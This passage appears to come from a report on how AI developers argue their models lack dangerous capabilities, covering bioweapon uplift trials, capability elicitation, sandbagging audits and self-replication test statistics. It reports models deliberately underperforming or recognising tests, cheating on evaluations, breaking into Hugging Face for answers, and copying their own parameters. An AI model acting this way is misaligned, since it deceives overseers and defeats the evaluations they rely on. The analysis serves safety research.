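Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers stated each task's goal but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

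Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial was too small to show that these models could not help novices, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

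Doubling the odds of finishing raises a 6.6% completion rate to about 12.3%. So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference. It would also have missed a tripling of the odds (a rise to about 17.4%) roughly one time in four.

The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

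To use more of this information, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The ratios below compare the success rate with AI to the rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect:

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three core tasks, pooled estimate | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

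The conclusion a developer can draw depends on its threshold. If the threshold is a tripling of novices' success on a typical task, the whole pooled interval falls below it. If the threshold is a doubling, the interval extends past it, so the trial does not establish inability, even though it found no significant effect on its main measure. The pooled figures also deserve less weight than a registered analysis because Hong and colleagues added them after the fact.

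The trial was easier than reality in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials and never had to join the tasks into one project. But it may have understated what AI can do for a novice, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model an image of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and stronger models or tools that automate laboratory work could produce a larger effect.

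UK AISI reached a more worrying conclusion from models released up to October 2025. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell task. UK AISI gave no success rates for these studies and no results for novices without AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model contributed. The heaviest users may also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

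The institute did publish a comparison for written work. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus-related procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds can look larger than the ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times as many people. That would still be higher than the ratio of 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. Both results could be right, since a novice with a correct plan can still make mistakes in the lab, such as contaminating the cells.

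### Why Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2

Anthropic no longer claims that its strongest models are below CB-1. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a summary of its system cards, that Claude Opus 5.5 is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively treated as CB-1. It therefore treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 too and adds safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests.

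In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, so it assumes the model has the ability and relies on a control argument. This assumption is not a finding that the model has enabled a novice to make a weapon. Trials like Hong and colleagues' make the approach reasonable, because a modest or uncertain benefit is hard to distinguish from a significant one.

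For CB-2, Anthropic still argues that Opus 5.5 lacks the relevant capability. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 in evaluations, and expert testers found that it had not overcome the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to generate original ideas and sometimes misrepresented published research because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concludes that a model with these weaknesses cannot replace scarce experts.

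The Mythos 5.1 card describes tests in which specialists worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given a 4 to any model it has tested. The safety margin is therefore one or two points on a subjective scale, which is smaller than the gap between the chemists' ratings.

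The margin looks smaller in another exercise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

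This resembles what CB-2 describes, because the model largely made up for missing expertise. But there were only five teams, the task was defensive and done on paper, and no team attempted it without the model. The specialists also may not have been among the few world-leading experts whom CB-2 concerns. In a separate exercise closer to the threshold, Anthropic's science fellows used the model to attempt designs that could cause mass harm, and reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible.

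Automated tests no longer give much support to the claim that Anthropic's models can't speed up weapons-relevant science. In a test of predicting and designing biological sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers among 57 people from the leading edge of the field's labour market. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk. A clear failure would have supported the claim, but once a model passes, the claim depends on how experts judge its open-ended work.

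Those experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 from which Anthropic had removed the safety training. Anthropic suspects this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the released model's, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompts and harnesses reduced some of the weaknesses, but the model still produced few new ideas.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is unlikely to have crossed CB-2. It objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risk. The objection is strong because the finding depends so much on judgement. More experts would help show whether the chemist who gave a 0 was an outlier or had used the model badly.

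A model can also be below CB-2 and still be dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. So a developer who reports only that a model is below CB-2 leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about uplift to experts.

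Anthropic assesses weaker models by comparing them with stronger ones. It concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5 is below CB-2 because stronger models are, and used only automated tests to measure its chemical and biological abilities. This saves months of expert work, but it assumes that a model weaker overall has no decisive strength that the stronger models lack. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of biological sequences. This exception probably does not change the conclusion, because Anthropic also reports that Haiku 5.5 struggled to turn those predictions into designs and to complete longer research tasks.

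### Discoveries in other fields

Anthropic's case for CB-2 relies partly on its models' failure to produce new ideas, but AI has recently produced results in other fields that appear to be new. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a good number turn out to be correct and new, developers could not argue that language models in general are incapable of original work, and would have to explain why their own model, or the field in question, is different.

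A difference between fields plausibly arises because a computer can check a formal proof, which lets a model try many ideas and quickly discard the failures. Testing a new biological design usually means making it and waiting for results. The manuscripts are therefore stronger evidence about weapons-relevant fields that depend mainly on mathematics, such as code-breaking, than about fields that depend on laboratories.

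Evidence from biology is harder to interpret. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. On the group's account, Claude built on the work of specialists, so the case is poor evidence that it could replace them, but it might still have sped them up. To estimate by how much, we would need to know how long the remaining work would have taken without Claude.

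### Whether experiments remain the limit

Some evidence suggests that progress in one field predicts progress in others. UK AISI cites METR's finding that time horizons have grown in many fields, including mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use. If weapons-relevant science followed the same trend, a large gain in mathematics would be a reason to repeat the biology tests. However, all three examples involve computer work. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial belonged to a generation that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks.

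Amdahl's law supports the argument that experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. If physical work takes 60% of a project's time, the project would go only 1.67 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. But this assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. If better advice made a quarter of them unnecessary, physical work would take 45% of the original time and the maximum speedup would rise to 2.2 times.

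AI may reduce the number of experiments researchers need. In Hong and colleagues' cell task, people with AI needed fewer attempts to succeed. UK AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. Slow laboratory work is a good reason to expect less acceleration in biology than in mathematics, but it is not enough to support a claim that a model cannot speed up research enough to threaten national security. The developer also has to show, for each field, how much research time is spent on physical work and how many fewer experiments are needed with the model.

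### Tests that use secret material

A developer without access to secret material cannot compare a model's answers with classified facts and may not know which questions to ask, but government testers can do both. The Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024 directed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, and the Energy Department, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, to develop nuclear and radiological risk tests that could use secret data. It also called for preparations for classified chemical and biological tests.

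Anthropic described one such arrangement in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

Such tests can correct a developer's misjudgments, since a model's answer might look alarming but be wrong, or look harmless but contain a fact the government has kept secret for decades. Publishing the details would be self-defeating, because the questions would show what the government considers important and the correct answers would confirm secret facts. UK AISI likewise withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

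If the government agreed, a developer could still publish who tested which version of the model, for how long, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the testers judged the model to be below a threshold fixed in advance. This would not give away secrets, but readers would have to trust the verdict, since they could not see how close the model came to the threshold or how well the testers had elicited its abilities.

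The review of Mythos 5.1 recommends giving an outside assessor all the non-public data when evidence is confidential but not classified, and answering its follow-up questions, so that it can publish its own conclusions. The review cites as a model a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report. A body with security clearance could do the same for classified tests, though its independence would also need checking. SecureBio, for instance, assessed Anthropic's report but had also helped to develop some of the virology tests that Anthropic uses.

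## Making sure the tests draw out the system's full ability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find a way to bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when the testers ask. It possesses the ability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate French as a professional would is reasonable, but giving it a French dictionary is not. An inability argument is about what a model possesses, but a test measures only what it exhibits, so the strength of the argument depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability.

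How much effort is enough depends on whom the testers represent. For misuse by people, the testers only have to be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a developer can judge this by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers and outperforms the lone terrorists it represents. Developers can't make the same comparison when the risk comes from the model itself, because it may deliberately perform below its ability.

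The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Remove refusals.
2. Give the model suitable tools and a suitable harness.
3. Raise the computing budget until scores level off.
4. Allow many attempts.
5. Train the model on similar tasks.
6. Let an independent team try.

### Refusals

In Palisade's replication experiment, GPT-5.1 refused the task in 42 of 127 runs and tried but failed in the other 85. If Air and colleagues had counted refusals as failures, they would have reported 127 failures. That would look like stronger evidence of inability, even though 42 of the runs did not test whether the model could do the task.

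A model trained to refuse harmful requests may attempt a task poorly instead of refusing it, and leaving refusals out of the count does not correct for this. It is therefore better to test a "helpful-only" version, which has no such training. This takes a developer little work, since earlier studies that Greenblatt and colleagues cite undid safety training with small amounts of fine-tuning. Outside testers may need the developer to supply such a version.

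Tests on helpful-only versions may also underestimate a system's ability. Anthropic suspected that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 was slightly weaker than the released model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against open refusals could leave a model that agrees to help but underperforms. Readers have reason to suspect that testers did not account for refusals if they used only the released model or do not say how many runs ended in a refusal.

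### Tools and harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
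|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The better score cost less to get, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

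OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

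ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that different companies' models can be compared fairly. An inability argument must instead use the highest score anyone can get, so Astra's 99.9% is the relevant figure here. For either purpose, it is a mistake to compare different models' scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

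A more elaborate harness can also make a model perform worse. METR (2024) found that the same model did noticeably worse with two well-known open-source harnesses than with METR's own very simple one. Testers therefore have to try several harnesses, which mainly takes skilled labour.

AI models can now do some of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, a 2026 paper, harnesses built by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 0.31 on one platform, compared with 0.17 for a harness it built for itself. The best harnesses exploited regularities in the benchmark, so part of the gain might not carry over to real tasks. When the aim is to show that a model lacks an ability, though, overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it.

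Transcripts are the best way to see whether testers have neglected the harness. OpenAI found its problem by reading attempts in which the model spent a long time on every move and made little progress. Transcripts also show where an attempt ended. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated industrial control network, but UK AISI notes that it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

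### Computing budgets and repeated attempts

A model working on a long task may fail because it runs out of tokens. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the strongest models' estimated 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

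The institute also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person takes to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This matters a great deal when testing for research acceleration, because real research projects take weeks or months.

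UK AISI found that on hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 40% to 60% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. Testing gets expensive quickly, but an attacker willing to pay does not need any special skill. In a study of simulated networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes the institute's prices from July 2026, when a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

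Some scores level off as models use more computing. METR's agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in 2024, and on a set of medical questions every model that UK AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the California research institute MIRI, finds a plateau in models from every period it examined.

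A plateau in scores shows a model's limit in one harness, and another harness may raise that limit. In the ARC-AGI-3 table, with the standard harness, going from medium to high reasoning effort added 16 points, the next step added 4.5 and the last added 3.4. A tester who saw only that column might have placed the model's limit not far above 63%. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes to test this by keeping the model fixed and adding tools one level at a time, first the ability to run tests, then to search code, then to write new tools. It hypothesizes that scores level off at each stage and rise again when the new tools let the model reach something new.

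Testers can also spend the budget on several shorter attempts, which helps if somebody can recognise the successful one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a case in which a trained checker picked the best of 100 solutions to each maths problem. This improved the score as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have, but made the model about 200 times as expensive to run. A successful attempt is easy to recognise in replication tests but harder to recognise in research tests, where a bad result can look like a good one.

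A single score at one token budget is not enough to judge whether a test drew out the system's full ability. Readers also need a curve of scores against budget, the number of attempts per task, and the share of runs that ended because they ran out of tokens.

### Training as a check

Further training after the initial, general stage can bring out abilities that no prompt has reached. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate on 195 tasks from 5% to 30% with a simple harness. METR's own work on prompts, tools and choosing between possible actions then raised it to 38%, but this second gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the model without this further training,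 which may have exaggerated the training's effect.

To find out how reliably training reveals a hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by "password-locking" them. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. A second group could then try to recover the ability without the password, and the model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

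Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and maths problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations by a weaker model recovered much less, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore regard the use of demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude as a weakness in Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.

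Without good demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the correct ones. This recovered most of the locked models' programming ability. It worked less well in maths when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because it produced too few correct answers to reinforce. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several methods on other password-locked models and again found fine-tuning worked best.

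Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for such training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Good demonstrations cost more than the computing, especially for tasks that take an expert weeks. Testers who used only prompts and tools have skipped this training, and those who used demonstrations from a weaker model have done it badly.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this concern by locking small models from the start of training rather than afterwards. Training still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as much data.

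### A second team

An independent team is less likely to share the developer's blind spots or interest in a low score. To make such work comparable, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has testers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and report both positive and negative results. The team should also match its effort to the attackers in the risk model, who differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power.

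The benefit of a second team varies widely. The Naptime project raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one kind of security flaw from 5% to 100%, whereas METR's work on GPT-4 added 8 points. On ARC-AGI-3, the outsiders had the weaker harness, and the developer found the problem. An outside team therefore needs the developer's best harness and knowledge of how the model works, as well as independence. The developer has to pay the team and give up some secrecy. A safety case should include who the outsiders were, how long they had and what access they got.

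### Improvements after release

Even a thorough test covers only the methods available at the time. Davidson and colleagues made the first broad estimates of what later methods add, using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computing power $C$ improves through some new method, and without that method a model would need computing power $C'$ to do equally well. The gain is then

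$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the methods reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% of the model's original training compute. For GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, 0.1% would be $50,000. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a model than to train one.

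These figures come from other researchers' published results rather than new experiments. Each gain applies to particular benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how far the gains add up when people combine methods. They recommended leaving a safety margin for such gains.

Newer measurements vary as much as the early ones. METR's 8 points suggested that little was left to gain, while the two settings on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled the score of a finished model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how competitors built programs around commercial models to improve answers step by step in response to feedback. MIRI estimates that users can make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute by using about 25 times as much compute to run the model, until scores level off.

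A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to such gains by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model if it gets too close to a threshold. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests regularly as new methods appear. For this to work, the developer has to retest the model when new harnesses come out. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* finds that companies' safety frameworks mostly call for another assessment after further training, and that they treat gains from better harnesses as an open problem.

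Once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can strip out the refusals, fine-tune the model on a dangerous task, build a new harness and run it with any budget, without the developer knowing. As Goemans and colleagues noted, the developer cannot recall the copies, so even if it repeats the tests and gets a worrying result, it cannot change who has the model. The red team also has to anticipate what every outside researcher might do to improve the model in later years, and Redwood Research doubts that any team can do that. The developer of an open-weight model must therefore forecast these improvements before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can measure them as they appear.

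### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of tests

The six steps mostly assume that the model tries to succeed. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which models recognised that they were being tested, changed their behaviour as a result, or imitated a weaker model's level of performance. Some of this behaviour occurred in situations that researchers had designed to elicit it, and some occurred because the models were instructed to do it. These studies show that models have many of the abilities sandbagging requires, but not that they use them in ordinary evaluations. Underperformance can also result from careless training, or from a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues compare such a developer to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions from regulators.

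Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, organised a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five versions of an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but behaved oddly in ways that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

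In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and calling all three honest models sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

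Training did much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the honest models, which made them look like sandbaggers. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model was holding back. It is not a problem for a developer making an inability argument, who needs to know how well the model can perform and can use the higher score whatever caused the improvement.

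Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not restore their performance, and neither did training them not to refuse. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on a subject they had never locked did little. Testers who want to rule out sandbagging on a replication task therefore need demonstrations of that task, or of one very like it.

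The contest had only two sandbagging models in its main round, both made from the same base model, and it used tests with clear right answers. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be easier to catch, because it might reveal its reasoning, or harder, because it might resist training meant to draw out its full ability.

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch a model of that time if it underperformed on purpose. That may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. In the best-known incidents with newer models, the models tried to raise their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, and one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers. But a high score counted as success in both cases, so the incidents are poor evidence of how the same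 models would behave if a high score led to restrictions. It is still uncertain whether the latest models hold back in dangerous-capability tests.

### Whether a weak model could fool its testers

Developers can fall into circular reasoning when they dismiss the worry about sandbagging by arguing that a model too weak to replicate or do research should also be too weak to deceive a team of experts about its abilities. The argument is circular if their evidence that the model is weak comes from the same tests whose results they are defending.

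*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes two claims a developer can argue for about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The first is that a model is unable to scheme, and the second is that it is unable to cause serious harm even if it schemes. Tests of harmful abilities support the second claim, but a scheming model could fail them deliberately, so they need separate support, such as evidence that the model is unable to scheme.

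How much outside evidence the tests need depends on how capable a model must be to sandbag convincingly. Suppose, as a simplification, that general ability runs from 0 to 100 and that models become dangerous at 60. If only models at 80 or above can sandbag convincingly, a model that tests poorly is either below 60 or above 80, and rough outside evidence that it is below 80 is enough to trust the result. If models can sandbag from 40 upwards, every dangerous model can do so. The developer would then have to show independently that the model is below 40, and could not clear a harmless model at 50 this way.

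The reply therefore holds when evidence from outside the disputed tests indicates that the model is not capable enough to sandbag. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out that underperforming would be to its advantage, whether its scores follow the trend from smaller models, and whether it fails hard tasks while succeeding at easier ones of the same kind. The first check has the same weakness as the disputed tests, since a model could underperform on it too. Underperforming at ordinary work is harder to hide, because engineers train models hard to do it well and customers notice when models do it badly.

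The reply is convincing for a small model that makes frequent mistakes in ordinary programming, but much less so for a frontier model near the threshold for research acceleration. A system that could replace a company's researchers would have to plan experiments and anticipate how other people will interpret the results, so it could surely think of deliberately doing badly on a test. Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were barely capable of such reasoning, but that most people would easily come up with the strategy. Sandbagging therefore probably becomes possible well before AI can fully automate research.

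The reply also covers only models that decide to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with just 7 billion parameters by training them to underperform, so the models did not need the cunning to do it on their own. If a developer might have trained a model this way, deliberately or by accident, the model's weakness is no reassurance that tests show its full ability.

Where the reply fails, the developer has to rely on training with good demonstrations, which are easier to get for replication than for research. An engineer can show every step of installing a model on a new machine, and anyone can check the result, but nobody can give a short demonstration of how to double the pace of a research programme. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that training may become unreliable once a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

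## How much a failed attempt proves

Even a model that makes a full effort, with good tools and good training, can fail every attempt by chance. If its true success rate is one in fifty, it is more likely than not to fail thirty times in a row. A run of failures is therefore compatible with a range of success rates, and an argument that the model is incapable has to hold for the highest rate in that range.

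### The highest rate that fits the failures

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject any value of $p$ that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so it is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out only rates above about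 3%.

In Palisade's replication experiment, GPT-5 failed all 47 attempts and GPT-5.1 failed all 85. The formula gives upper limits of 6.2% and 3.5% on their success rates. If GPT-5's true success rate were 6.2%, it would have had a one in twenty chance of failing every time.

GPT-5.4, the next model in the family that Palisade tested, came out four months after GPT-5.1 and succeeded in 33% of attempts. This doesn't contradict the limit of 3.5%, which applies only to GPT-5.1. But a developer who had assumed that the next model would be about as weak would have been wrong by a factor of nearly ten. The stages that Air and colleagues recorded would have been a better warning than the totals:

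| Stage reached | GPT-5 (47 attempts) | GPT-5.1 (85 attempts) | GPT-5.4 (36 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 45 | 77 | 34 |
| Copied the parameters | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| Started the copy | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Copy answered requests | 0 | 0 | 12 |

GPT-5.1 reached the last stage once, so only one of its 85 failed attempts tested whether it could get a running copy to answer. The failures are good evidence that the model rarely completed the whole task with that harness, but poor evidence that it was far from doing so.

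### Small rates and many attempts

A success rate of a few per cent, or even 0.1%, matters because a system in use may get far more attempts than testers gave it. At 0.1% per attempt, 10,000 attempts produce ten successes on average, and the chance of no successes is about one in 22,000. The next table shows how many failures in a row testers need to rule out various success rates.

| Rate to rule out | Failures needed | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
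|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 0.01 |

For replication, the 3,000 attempts in the third row are affordable, but the 3 million in the last row hardly are. Air and colleagues put the cost of a machine that can run Qwen3.5-122B at $5 to $8 an hour. If each attempt takes an hour, 3,000 attempts cost $15,000 to $24,000, and 3 million cost $15 million to $24 million.

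A developer might want to show that a system has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once in 10,000 attempts. Its success rate per attempt would have to be below about five in a million. Supporting that claim would take about 584,000 failed test attempts, or about 58 for every attempt the system might make in use.

The risk also depends on what a failed attempt costs the system. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, treat a dangerous task as a chain of steps that the system has to complete in order. In their model, a failure may send the system back to the beginning, or it may cost only the failed attempt. With a success rate of $p$ at each of $k$ steps and $B$ attempts in all, where each attempt is at one step, the chance of finishing is approximately

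$$B p^k \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

respectively, as long as the result is small. For four steps, a 1% success rate at each and 100 attempts, the chance is about one in a million if every failure sends the system back. If the system keeps its progress, it finishes in nearly 2% of such campaigns (by exact calculation, since the approximation is rough here).

The same test results can therefore support very different claims, depending on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose testers start a model at each of four steps ten times, and it always fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that these results support, at 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% that the model completes the task in 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but in only 10 attempts if they erase none. A system that can return to a server it has already broken into is closer to the second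 case.

Aircraft engineers had this problem long before AI developers. For them, the rare event is a software failure, and an hour without one is like a failed attempt by a dangerous model. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of only $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers would wait an average of over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

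Extrapolation did not help much. A reliability growth model predicts a program's future failure rate from how the rate fell as engineers removed earlier bugs. For one program that Butler and Finelli examined, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate was low enough. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the difficulty more simply. If a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

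$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After $t_0$ safe hours, the chance of another $t_0$ safe hours is one half, so evidence for a billion safe hours takes a billion hours of testing. Applied to attempts instead of hours, the same rule gives GPT-5.1 even odds of a success within its next 85 attempts, and more than a 99% chance within its next 10,000. These odds are pessimistic because they assume testers know nothing about the model beyond its failures, and testers usually know more. Without that knowledge, the failures are only weak evidence that the model will keep failing.

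### What more runs cannot cure

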